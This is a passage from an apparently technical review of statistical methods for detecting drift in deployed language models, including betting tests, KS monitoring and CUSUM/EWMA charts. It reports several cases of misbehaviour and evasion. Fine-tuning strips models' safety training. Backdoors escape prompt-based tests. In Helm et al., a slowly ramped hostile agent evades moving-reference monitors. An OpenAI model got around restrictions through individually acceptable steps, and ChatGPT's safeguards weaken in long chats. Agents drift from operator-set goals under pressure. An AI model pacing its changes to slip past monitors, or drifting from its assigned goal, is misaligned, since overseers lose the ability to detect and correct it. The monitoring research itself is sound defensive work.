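Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved 10 checkpoints of each model and compared each one with the original model on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. With up to 2,000 prompts per test and no tolerance, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further away. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection but didn't lower the eventual detection rate.

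When each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The same test on the 10 fine-tuned Llama checkpoints produced false alarms in 2 of 24 runs (8%) for one checkpoint and none for the other nine.

Their comparison with repeated KS testing is less convincing. Running a KS test after every batch of 25 prompts produced false alarms in 4 of 72 runs (5.6%), barely above the intended 5%, compared with 1 of 72 for the betting test. The mathematical argument against repeating ordinary tests is sound, but this experiment shows little increase in false alarms.

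The test can't detect a change that the prompts never trigger. Richter and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, where a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The exponential growth of wealth also doesn't remove the limit on detecting small harmful shares. With no tolerance, the test will eventually detect a 4% share of harmful outputs, but the average gain per prompt is at most 4% of what it would be if every output were harmful.

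### How much change to tolerate

A test with no tolerance will eventually raise an alarm for any change in the scores, however trivial, but some change is usually acceptable. Richter and colleagues tried setting the tolerance to the size of change an operator would already accept.

For toxicity, the researchers set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. They fine-tuned the model on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and turning code into text. Average toxicity rose in all five versions, and the test detected all five in every run at this tolerance. One version was more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less. The detection rate fell as the researchers raised the tolerance toward 0.076, the distance to that model.

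For translation, they set the tolerance to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. This gave a tolerance of 0.0072 for Llama 3 8B, whose translation score (BLEU, on a 0-to-1 scale) rose from 0.168 to 0.177 with the examples. They then used the test to compare Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

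The same rule gave a much larger tolerance for larger models. Worked examples raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, and the resulting tolerance was 0.0604, more than eight times the previous one. With that tolerance, the test found no difference between Llama without examples and Aya-23-35B in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's score of 0.123 was over 50% higher. This was the intended result, since the gap between the models was about as large as the effect of the examples, but a harmful change of the same size would also have passed. An acceptable change in settings is a reasonable starting point for the tolerance only if it has a small effect on the behavior being tested.

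The tolerance is also hard to measure. When Richter and colleagues estimated the distance between Llama and two of its fine-tuned checkpoints, the estimate kept rising as the network producing it trained on more data, right up to the full dataset. A tolerance estimated from a large dataset will therefore be too lenient for a test with a few hundred prompts. So they estimate the tolerance with the same batch size and maximum number of prompts that the test will use.

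Using a tolerance is another reason to keep comparing new versions with the same early version. If the tolerance is 0.015 and each of ten successive updates moves a model by 0.01, comparing each version only with the one before should raise no alarm, even though the total distance could reach 0.10.

### Leong's 800 runs

Leong tested KS monitoring on a larger scale, with 800 simulated streams of prompts. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered sets, and the monitor tracked a safety filter's scores for those prompts. Leong used four filters, two window sizes (100 and 200) and 20 random seeds for each combination.

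The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts raised none. The monitor met both conditions in 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them the alarm came before the change, and in 45 the harmless stream also set off an alarm (7 runs had both problems).

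The false-alarm rates and the average delays varied by filter:

| Filter | False-alarm rate | Delay, paraphrased harmful prompts | Delay, prompts with adversarial strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 35 prompts | 25 prompts |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 70 prompts | 28 prompts |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 86 prompts | 28 prompts |
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28 prompts | 37 prompts |

The false-alarm rates are not fully independent measurements, because Leong drew the harmless test prompts from the same pool that set the alarm limits.

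The 86.8% figure is weak evidence about subtle drift, because every stream switched abruptly and most of the altered prompts were plainly harmful. When Leong phased in paraphrased harmful prompts over a span of 50 prompts, DeBERTa's KS monitor took 94 prompts on average to raise an alarm. It took 210 when the change was spread over 200 prompts. The experiment measured changes in what users asked, so it doesn't show how well KS detects changes in a model's answers.

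One of the five sets shows how readily KS responds to harmless change. Its prompts were long texts containing a harmful passage, but Leong's program cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 prompts, so the filters received only harmless text. The monitor still succeeded in 143 of 160 runs (89%), slightly above its overall rate.

Leong also ran MMD on the filters' embeddings for 120 streams and detected the change in all of them. Every detection came 100 prompts after the change, the earliest possible point because the program tested only complete windows of altered prompts. KS could raise an alarm on a window that mixed old and new prompts, so its delays aren't comparable with MMD's. MMD's false-alarm rate, measured on only 30 harmless windows per filter, ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard.

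The two monitors complement each other because they use different data. MMD can detect a change in the prompts even when the filter's scores stay the same, while KS on those scores cannot. But MMD raised its alarm at the same point in every run, so the timing did not indicate which changes were larger.

A betting test also detected the change in all 120 streams. The number of reference scores mattered more than the choice of test. With 500 reference scores, the betting test seemed better at detecting weak changes than KS with 100. When Leong gave both tests the same 500 scores, KS needed an average of 28 prompts to detect the change and the betting test needed 36.

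### A distance has no direction

All of these tests can show that behavior has changed, but not that it has become worse. A model that becomes much safer can differ from its earlier version as much as one that becomes much more dangerous. The tolerance doesn't help, because it limits the size of a change in either direction.

With KS, an operator can at least see which way the scores moved. In the five-score example, 80% of the old outputs and 20% of the new ones scored 0.12 or less, so the scores went up. The operator can then read a sample of outputs from the part of the scale where the curves differ to see whether the new outputs are more harmful or perhaps only about more sensitive subjects.

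Another option is a test that looks only for harmful changes, so it should not raise an alarm if the model improves. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for raising an alarm only when a chosen measure of risk rises significantly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same kind of rule, which compares the average risk since monitoring began with the baseline risk plus a tolerance.

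That running average reacts slowly to drift that starts late. Suppose the risk is 0.10 for 1,000 batches and then doubles to 0.20. After another 100 batches, the average is only 0.109. With a tolerance of 0.02, the average takes 250 batches at the higher risk to reach the limit of 0.12, and more data is needed after that to show with confidence that it has exceeded the limit.

Measuring risk usually requires labels from people, which are scarce. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tackles the case where there are none. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) combines a few labels with cheap predictions for every prompt. Each label produces an estimate

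Z = μ + (Y − m(X)) / r(X)

where μ is the average prediction over all prompts, m(X) is the prediction for this prompt, Y is the human label, and r(X) is how likely the operator was to pick this prompt compared with picking at random. The wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where δ is the margin and λ is the size of the bet, which can't be negative.

Suppose Y is 1 if a person judges the answer harmful and 0 if not. The predictions average 0.03, and the prediction for this prompt is 0.2. The operator picks prompts at random, so r(X) = 1. If the person judges the answer harmful, Z is 0.83, and with λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the wealth grows by 7.8%. If not, Z is −0.17 and the wealth falls by 2.2%. In the long run, the wealth grows only if the harm rate is above 5%.

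### Harm in a small part of the traffic

A test of overall risk can miss harm that affects only one group of people or one kind of content. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs several monitors in parallel. One compares the frequencies of short character sequences to measure how much the text as a whole has changed. Others track attacks on people's identity, the toxicity filter's average score, its uncertainty, and the share of all comments that are toxic but get past it. An alarm from any monitor triggers retraining of the filter.

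They tested the monitors on two changes. One was from earlier to later comments in Civil Comments, a collection from news sites. The other was from ordinary toxic comments to DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. An asterisk marks an alarm:

| Monitor | Alarm limit | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts overall | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
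| Rate of identity attacks | +0.005 | +0.033* | no data |
| Average toxicity score | +0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141* |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | +0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219* |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +0.005 | +0.012* | +0.131* |

The Civil Comments result is a real example of sub-threshold harm. Identity attacks rose by 3.3 percentage points and the filter let more toxic comments through, but its average score hardly changed, so someone monitoring only that average would have missed both changes.

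The results are weaker evidence that the overall distance is a poor monitor, because Xin and colleagues set the limits by hand. The limit of 0.30 was so high that even a switch to a completely different dataset didn't reach it. A lower limit might have caught both changes.

The limit for missed comments may instead cause too many false alarms. The filter missed about 7.7% of the 6,500 comments in the later Civil Comments batch. If the reference batch was the same size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, so a limit of 0.5 points would produce a false alarm about 13% of the time. The measured rise of 1.2 points is 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Xin and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, and letting any one of several monitors trigger an alarm makes false alarms more likely.

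The most useful monitors, which counted identity attacks and missed toxic comments, also needed the most information because both counts require labels. The researchers already had labels for these datasets, but a live service would have to wait for human reviews or use a rougher substitute. The count of missed comments can also rise just because users post more toxic ones, even if the filter catches the same proportion as before.

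### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo and colleagues take the opposite approach in *SAHOO*, and combine several distances into one number. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answer with its first answer to the same task:

index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic part is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers. The distributional part is the Wasserstein distance between earlier and recent embeddings. The structural part averages the relative changes in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1. The lexical part compares how often each word appears. The researchers chose the weights and an alarm limit of 0.44 to match people's judgments of which answers had drifted.

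The researchers had Qwen3-8B revise its own answers for up to 20 rounds on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. The index averaged 0.320 on coding, where the quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795. It averaged 0.354 on truthfulness, where the quality score rose only from 0.678 to 0.704 and they counted 170 violations of their rules, including 91 fabrications. Both averages were well below 0.44 and differed by only 0.034, so the index barely distinguished useful revision from revision with fabricated claims.

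The formula makes this likely. Suppose a revised answer means nearly the same as the original but has a new layout and different wording. If its semantic part is 0.1, its distributional and structural parts are each 0.5, and its lexical part is 0.4, its index is 0.34, about the average in the experiment. An answer that keeps the layout and most of the words but changes one key fact could score close to zero.

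The averages also hide variation between tasks. Across all 189 tasks, the index had a mean of 0.335 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If it roughly follows a bell curve, about a fifth of the tasks were above the alarm limit. Some of the paper's figures conflict, which makes the results harder to trust. The paper gives the number of tasks used to set the weights and limit as both 6 and 18, and the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

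Like the seven-trait monitor, the index may miss a problem that was there from the start, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. They pair it with explicit rules, such as a ban on fabrication, and it was those rules that exposed the 91 fabrications.

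## Charts that accumulate small changes over time

An operator who compares each week's outputs with a reference can still miss slow drift, because every weekly result may fall just short of significance even when they all lean the same way. A control chart can detect this pattern by carrying evidence forward from one check to the next. Factories have used control charts for about a century to notice when a machine is slipping out of adjustment.

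A chart takes one number, x, from each batch of outputs. This number is the batch's average risk score minus the average for the reference batches, divided by the standard deviation of the reference batches' averages. As long as nothing changes, x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the earlier bell-curve example, single scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, so averages of 100 independent outputs have a standard deviation of 0.008, and x = 1 means that the batch's average is 0.008 above the reference average. A judge's ratings or a trait reading would work the same way.

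The simplest chart is the 3-sigma rule, which raises an alarm when a single batch is more than three standard deviations from the reference. The rule is applied to each batch separately, so a hundred batches in a row at x = 1 would count no more toward an alarm than a single one.

### CUSUM, EWMA and the slope test

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running sum:

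C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k), starting from C_0 = 0

The chart alarms when C reaches the limit h. The allowance k is the amount by which a batch must exceed the reference before it adds anything to the sum. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to catch quickly, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. To catch falls as well as rises, the operator keeps a second sum with −x_t in place of x_t.

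While nothing has changed, the sum falls by k per batch on average, so it keeps returning to zero. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) describes this as a built-in reset. A long period without change therefore doesn't make the chart less sensitive to later drift.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 15 observations. The mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth, but no observation reaches three standard deviations from the reference. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the cumulative sum goes from 0.14 at the seventh observation to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and then 5.91, so it exceeds h and triggers the alarm at the twelfth.

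The sum also gives a rough estimate of the size of the shift, which is k plus C divided by the number of observations since C was last zero. Here that is 0.5 + 5.91/11, or about 1.04 standard deviations, somewhat below the true 1.3. The last zero also suggests when the change began, but in this example it points to the second observation, which is six too early.

An EWMA is a running average that gives recent batches more weight:

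z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1), starting from z_0 = 0

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.2, the latest batch gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The chart alarms when z is further from zero than

L × √(λ/(2 − λ))

where L sets the width of the limits. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit is 0.98. (The exact formula makes the limit slightly narrower for the first few batches.) A small λ gives the chart a long memory, as in CUSUM, and λ = 1 turns it into a rule about single batches.

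A slope test fits a straight line to the last n batches and asks whether it rises. If t̄ is the average batch number and x̄ the average score, then

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(x_t − x̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

standard error = 1 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

The operator divides the slope by its standard error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, say, 3. This test doesn't need a reference mean, because it measures only change within the window. For the same reason, it can miss behavior that worsens quickly and then levels off, as it did in most of the published experiments. Once the window contains only the level part, the slope returns to zero, while a CUSUM with a frozen reference continues to climb.

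### Average run length

The average run length, or mean number of observations before an alarm, should be long when there is no drift, because every alarm is then false, and short after a shift. For the 3-sigma rule it is simply 1/p, where p is the chance that any one observation crosses a limit. With no drift, p is 0.0027 and the average is 370. CUSUM and EWMA need numerical methods, because their successive values depend on each other. The textbook chapter uses the R package spc and gives these values for charts that watch both directions:

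| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | 3-sigma rule | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the 3-sigma rule, with fewer false alarms. The 3-sigma rule is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so operators often run both. CUSUM and this EWMA are practically equivalent.

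Even with an average of 465 batches before a false alarm, the chance of one in the first 100 batches is about 19%, because run lengths roughly follow an exponential distribution. An operator who cares only about rising risk can drop the sum that detects decreases, which doubles the average to about 930.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) compared CUSUM with the 3-sigma rule on simulated streams of medical images. In the simulation, a hospital's software expected CT scans sliced in one direction and received 100 images a day for 60 days. Up to 1% of each day's images had the wrong orientation in the first month, and 3 to 5% did in the second. The researchers charted each day's average similarity to correct images. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The 3-sigma rule flagged day 37 and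 then stopped flagging, so staff might well have dismissed it as a fluke.

Raising the allowance from 0.10 to 0.50 lengthened CUSUM's delay from two days to four. Neither setting produced a false alarm, but 30 quiet days are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. The comparison may also have been unfair to the 3-sigma rule. The paper describes setting the rule's limits from the spread of individual images, but daily averages of 100 images vary only about a tenth as much.

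In another test, children's chest X-rays began to appear among adult ones. CUSUM detected the change quickly, but it had also raised several false alarms beforehand.

### One slow ramp

All the shifts in the table are sudden. For a gradual shift, suppose x has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that starts at zero and rises by 0.01 per batch. In the risk-score example, this is a rise of 0.00008 per batch, or 0.008 after 100 batches. Leaving out the noise at first makes x exactly 0.01 × t at batch t, which shows how each rule responds to the trend alone.

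The 3-sigma rule has to wait until 0.01 × t = 3, which is batch 300.

CUSUM adds nothing until x passes the allowance of 0.5 at batch 50. It then adds 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. After n more batches the sum is 0.01 × n(n + 1)/2, which passes the alarm threshold of 5 when n = 32, at batch 82.

The EWMA trails the ramp by 0.01 × (1 − λ)/λ, which is 0.04 when λ = 0.2. The EWMA passes its limit of 0.98 at batch 102.

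For the slope test, the slope is always 0.01 and only the standard error changes. With 103 batches the standard error is 0.0033, so the slope is three standard errors above zero.

The same arithmetic gives the alarm batch for faster and slower ramps:

| Rise per batch | 3-sigma rule | CUSUM | EWMA | Slope test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 15 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 82 | 102 | 103 |
| 0.005 | 600 | 145 | 200 | 163 |

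Halving the slope doubles the time the 3-sigma rule takes to detect drift. It increases the slope test's detection time by a factor of only about 1.6, because the test's standard error shrinks quickly as the window grows. But the slope test needs a long window, because a slope of 0.01 is only about one standard error over 50 batches.

CUSUM can detect slow ramps sooner with a smaller allowance, k. If k is 0.25, a limit of about 8.4 keeps the average run length near 465, and the alarm for the 0.01 ramp comes at batch 66 instead of 82. However, the smaller allowance makes CUSUM slower to respond to large, sudden shifts.

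These figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the methods have different false-alarm rates. Over 103 batches with no drift, the 3-sigma rule has about a 24% chance of a false alarm and CUSUM about 20%. A slope test run once, at batch 103, has a 0.3% chance. If the operator accepted a 20% chance for that single test, the slope would need to reach only 1.28 standard errors, which this ramp does at batch 59. Running the test after every batch would raise the false-alarm rate.

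Noise tends to make both methods alarm earlier, especially the 3-sigma rule. Long before the mean reaches 3, an unusually high batch is likely to cross the limit. The rule has about an even chance of alarming by batch 93, when the mean is only 0.93. CUSUM usually alarms before batch 82, because noise often leaves the sum above zero when the mean reaches the allowance. CUSUM still has the advantage on this ramp, but it is much smaller than the gap between batches 82 and 300 without noise.

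### The reference can hide the drift

The ramp example assumes that the reference stays frozen. Suppose instead that the operator recomputes it from the previous 50 batches, to keep up with harmless changes in traffic. On average those batches are 25.5 batches old, so on the 0.01 ramp the present mean is always

0.01 × 25.5 = 0.255

above the reference. This is below the allowance of 0.5, so the sum tends to fall by 0.245 per batch and never builds up. After 1,000 batches, the average risk score in the example has risen from 0.10 to 0.18, and the gap is still 0.255.

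With noise, the chart would occasionally alarm. For a constant gap of 0.25, the average run length is about 139, compared with 465 for no drift. But an operator who investigates an alarm by comparing the latest outputs with the 50 batches before them will find almost no difference, and will probably attribute the alarm to chance.

For any window of w batches, the gap is the slope times (w + 1)/2. With a window of 50, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 misses every ramp slower than about 0.02 per batch. Doubling the window to 100 raises the gap on the 0.01 ramp to 0.505, which exceeds k by only 0.005 per batch, so the sum would take 1,000 batches to reach 5.

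Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) demonstrated both sides of the problem in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, using five AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10, such as those about the weather, had answers that changed over time. At each step, they asked every agent the same questions, measured how much the answers differed from those at other times, and summarized the whole group's state as one number.

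With limits set from steps 100 to 300 and then frozen, the chart soon gave repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning new facts. Limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly avoided these false alarms.

The researchers then made one agent turn hostile at step 400. It began to answer other agents with a planted phrase instead of real information, with a probability that rose to 75%. The moving chart easily detected the change when the rise took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the behavior, so it raised few alarms. During the slow attack, the other agents' accuracy fell gradually and settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack, when it partly recovered.

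The researchers simulated each case 100 times, with a simple stand-in for the language model, and slower attacks set off fewer alarms at every sensitivity they tried. They also proved that, for any moving reference of this kind, a slow enough attacker can shift the group by any amount up to a ceiling that depends on the system. They conjecture that every monitor faces the same choice between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow attacks.

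Like the 3-sigma rule, their charts used only the latest value, but the 0.255 calculation suggests that CUSUM would have had the same trouble. The researchers also computed each step's number using data from later steps, which gave the monitor an advantage it wouldn't have in real use.

A frozen reference keeps slow drift visible, but it also means the chart will eventually alarm on harmless change. If a new group of customers raises the average risk score by 0.004, which is half a standard deviation, CUSUM will alarm after about 38 batches. Larger batches make this worse. With 10,000 outputs per batch, the standard deviation falls to 0.0008, so a rise of 0.0004 triggers an alarm just as quickly. At that size, it makes more sense to base the allowance on the smallest rise in risk that would matter than on half a standard deviation.

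### Compromises

Changes in what users ask don't affect results on a fixed set of test prompts, so the operator can freeze the reference for those prompts and let the reference for live traffic move. Helm and colleagues used fixed questions, but the right answers to 10 of them kept changing, so the chart with the frozen reference still raised alarms. Charting only the 40 questions with permanent answers might have avoided those alarms and still revealed the slow attack, though the researchers didn't test this.

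The operator can also leave a gap between the reference and the present. If the operator skips the latest 100 batches and uses the 50 before them as the reference, the difference on the 0.01 ramp rises from 0.255 to 1.255, and CUSUM builds up quickly. It would still miss a ramp of 0.002 per batch, where the difference is only about 0.25.

With approved resets, the reference stays frozen until the chart alarms. A reviewer then reads a sample of outputs and, if the change is harmless, approves a new reference and restarts the chart. Zamzmi and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals, where a clinical team would examine each alarm and decide whether to recalibrate. If the change is harmful, Xie suggests responses such as returning to an earlier version, conducting an audit, or suspending one feature.

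After a repair, the operator may want extra sensitivity in case the repair didn't work. Starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. When there is no shift, the average run length falls only from 465 to 430.

Resets can also let drift through a little at a time, as can comparing each model version only with the previous one. To guard against this, the operator can keep the original reference and set a maximum distance from it for routine approvals. Any version beyond that distance would require a full safety evaluation.

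### What the optimality theorems assume

CUSUM has unusually strong mathematical support. In its general form, each observation adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

where f₀ is the distribution before the change and f₁ the one after. An observation more typical of f₁ pushes the sum up, and one more typical of f₀ pushes it down. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean moves from 0 to δ, this simplifies to

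ℓ(x) = δ × (x − δ/2)

Apart from the constant factor δ, this is the chart already described with k = δ/2, which is why the allowance is usually half the shift.

Page found the CUSUM chart by intuition, and the proofs came later. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews the main results. They concern a chart's worst-case delay, which is its average delay in detecting a change that comes at the least favorable time and after the least favorable data. Lorden showed that, among all rules with at least a given average run length, CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rare. Moustakides later proved that a slightly modified CUSUM achieves exactly the shortest delay for any required run length.

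For long run lengths, the best possible delay is roughly

log(average run length) / D

where D measures how different the two distributions are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the bell curves, D is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about five observations to the delay when δ is 1. But halving the shift quadruples the delay.

These theorems assume that the change is sudden, that the observations are independent, and that the operator knows both distributions. All three assumptions can be false for deployed language models.

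On a ramp, the distribution keeps moving after the change begins, so no single f₁ describes it. CUSUM still works, as the ramp example shows, but the theorems no longer establish that it is the fastest rule. The ramp doesn't affect false alarms, which depend only on the behavior before the change.

**Correlated outputs.** Correlation is more damaging because it can multiply false alarms. Batches may be correlated because one busy customer accounts for several in a row, because an agent's earlier output becomes part of its next prompt, or, as Xie points out, because users adapt to previous answers. If successive batches have a correlation of 0.2 that decays geometrically with distance, the variance of a long sum is (1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 1.5 times as large as for independent batches. I calculate roughly that this would cut CUSUM's average run length to about a fifth of the intended 465.

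Xie and colleagues describe an extension of the theory to dependent data, which replaces each likelihood with the likelihood given all earlier observations. It is close to optimal under certain conditions when false alarms are rare, but it requires a model of how each score depends on the past, which an operator is unlikely to have. A more practical approach is to send test prompts in fresh sessions, so that one answer can't affect the next, and to set the limit from long stretches of real harmless traffic, kept in order.

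When the reference distribution is unknown, the operator has to estimate it, and any error affects every later batch. The mean of 16 reference batches has a standard error of 0.25. If it is off by that much, the chart alarms after about 139 harmless batches on average instead of 465. Widening the limits is a sensible remedy. In the textbook chapter's example with 100 reference observations, raising the EWMA's L from 2.938 to 3.384 gives a 90% chance that the true average run length is at least 465.

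The distribution after the change is harder to specify because nobody knows in advance how a model will go wrong. One solution is to compute the likelihood ratio for many possible shifts and use the largest. This usually requires reprocessing past data at every step, so practical versions use only a limited window of recent data. The method also works only for shifts within a family that the operator can write down, such as bell curves with different means, and free text has no obvious family of that kind.

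### Learning what to watch

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that learns the likely change as it runs. Like the betting test for comparing two models, the method gains wealth when it predicts a change correctly, but it needs only one stream of data and a calibration set. This set is a small sample from before any change and serves as a frozen reference.

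At each step, a classifier that has seen only past data produces a function f, which gives high values to texts that look like the suspected new behavior. When the next text X arrives, the return on the bet is

r = f(X) − (average of f over the calibration set)

and the wealth M becomes

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × (1 + λr_t), starting from M_0 = 0

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the researchers fix at 0.5. The 1 added at every step is a new unit of money to bet. It keeps the monitor able to respond to a change at any time, much as the barrier at zero does for CUSUM.

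The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a limit, say 500. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so expected wealth grows only by the one unit added at each step. The monitor therefore runs for at least 500 steps on average before a false alarm. This holds however the classifier sets the bets, provided it never trains on the calibration set. If a change makes every bet gain 5%, wealth grows from zero to 500 in 66 steps.

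The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large. In simulations, calibration sets of 30 examples were enough for average run lengths of up to 10,000, and sets of 10 fell short only at that highest target. The guarantee is also weaker than the earlier betting test's, which caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a limit of 500, this monitor could have up to a 20% chance of a false alarm in its first 100 steps.

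The researchers tried several ways of choosing f. One trains a classifier on embeddings. Another asks a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and trains on the answers. A third averages the wealth of the first two.

In a test on restaurant reviews in which mentions of atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, the monitor that generated its own questions usually found the right one and was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true difference in advance. A fixed monitor that measured similarity to a written description of the change was surprisingly slow, even though the description was correct. In a test on bird photographs in which the share showing yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, the averaged monitor was fastest and the question-based monitor was second.

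The most realistic test used AI-drafted clinical notes for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The researchers monitored the corrections that doctors made to the drafts. All the learning monitors detected the update faster than the fixed ones, but this time embeddings worked better than questions, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped explain the alarm, because the answers to them showed that doctors were deleting less unnecessary text than before. This agreed with the doctors' reports that the drafts had improved.

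The method therefore works with unknown distributions, but its guarantee still assumes independent observations. Every experiment used one sudden change, so nobody has shown how the monitor performs when change is gradual. The frozen calibration set should keep slow drift detectable, though the classifier might take longer to learn a slight difference between early and late texts. As with any judge, the language model that answers the questions must also stay the same.

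## Drift within one conversation or agent run

A control chart compares many batches of outputs with a long, stable history, and a single conversation or agent run has neither. Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 agent runs, which averaged 8.3 steps. A CUSUM with the usual settings needs about ten observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so many of those runs would have ended before the chart raised an alarm.

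Observations within a run also depend heavily on one another. A model reads its earlier replies before writing each new one, so one mistake can affect everything after it. If drift begins with the first message, the run has no drift-free stretch to use as a reference, and the operator needs one from other runs.

Harm can also lie in the order of the steps, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then emails a summary to an outsider. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal model built to work alone for long periods got around restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can halt it. When the company replayed some earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only minor cases. OpenAI published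 no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI described a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

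OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they scored its severity too low. A long conversation could therefore make the model's answers less safe while the classifiers score their severity too low. The statement gives no figures for how often this happens or after how many messages.

In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up gradually. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI chose difficult cases and didn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from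 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

### Goal drift

An agent can also drift from the job its operator gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed it toward the other goal, but none contained a direct instruction to switch.

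The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

drift score = share of budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share under pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero. A safety filter would not block these purchases, because buying a stock is harmless whichever goal it serves.

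The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt emphasized that this was the agent's only goal.

The agents did worse when they had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer temporary phase. Agents were also more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones. A monitor that scores only an agent's actions would miss this kind of drift, because the agent is failing to act.

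To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which caused little drift in most cases. They then restored the user messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, and drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier replies and that context length alone matters less, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

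### Newer agents can inherit drift

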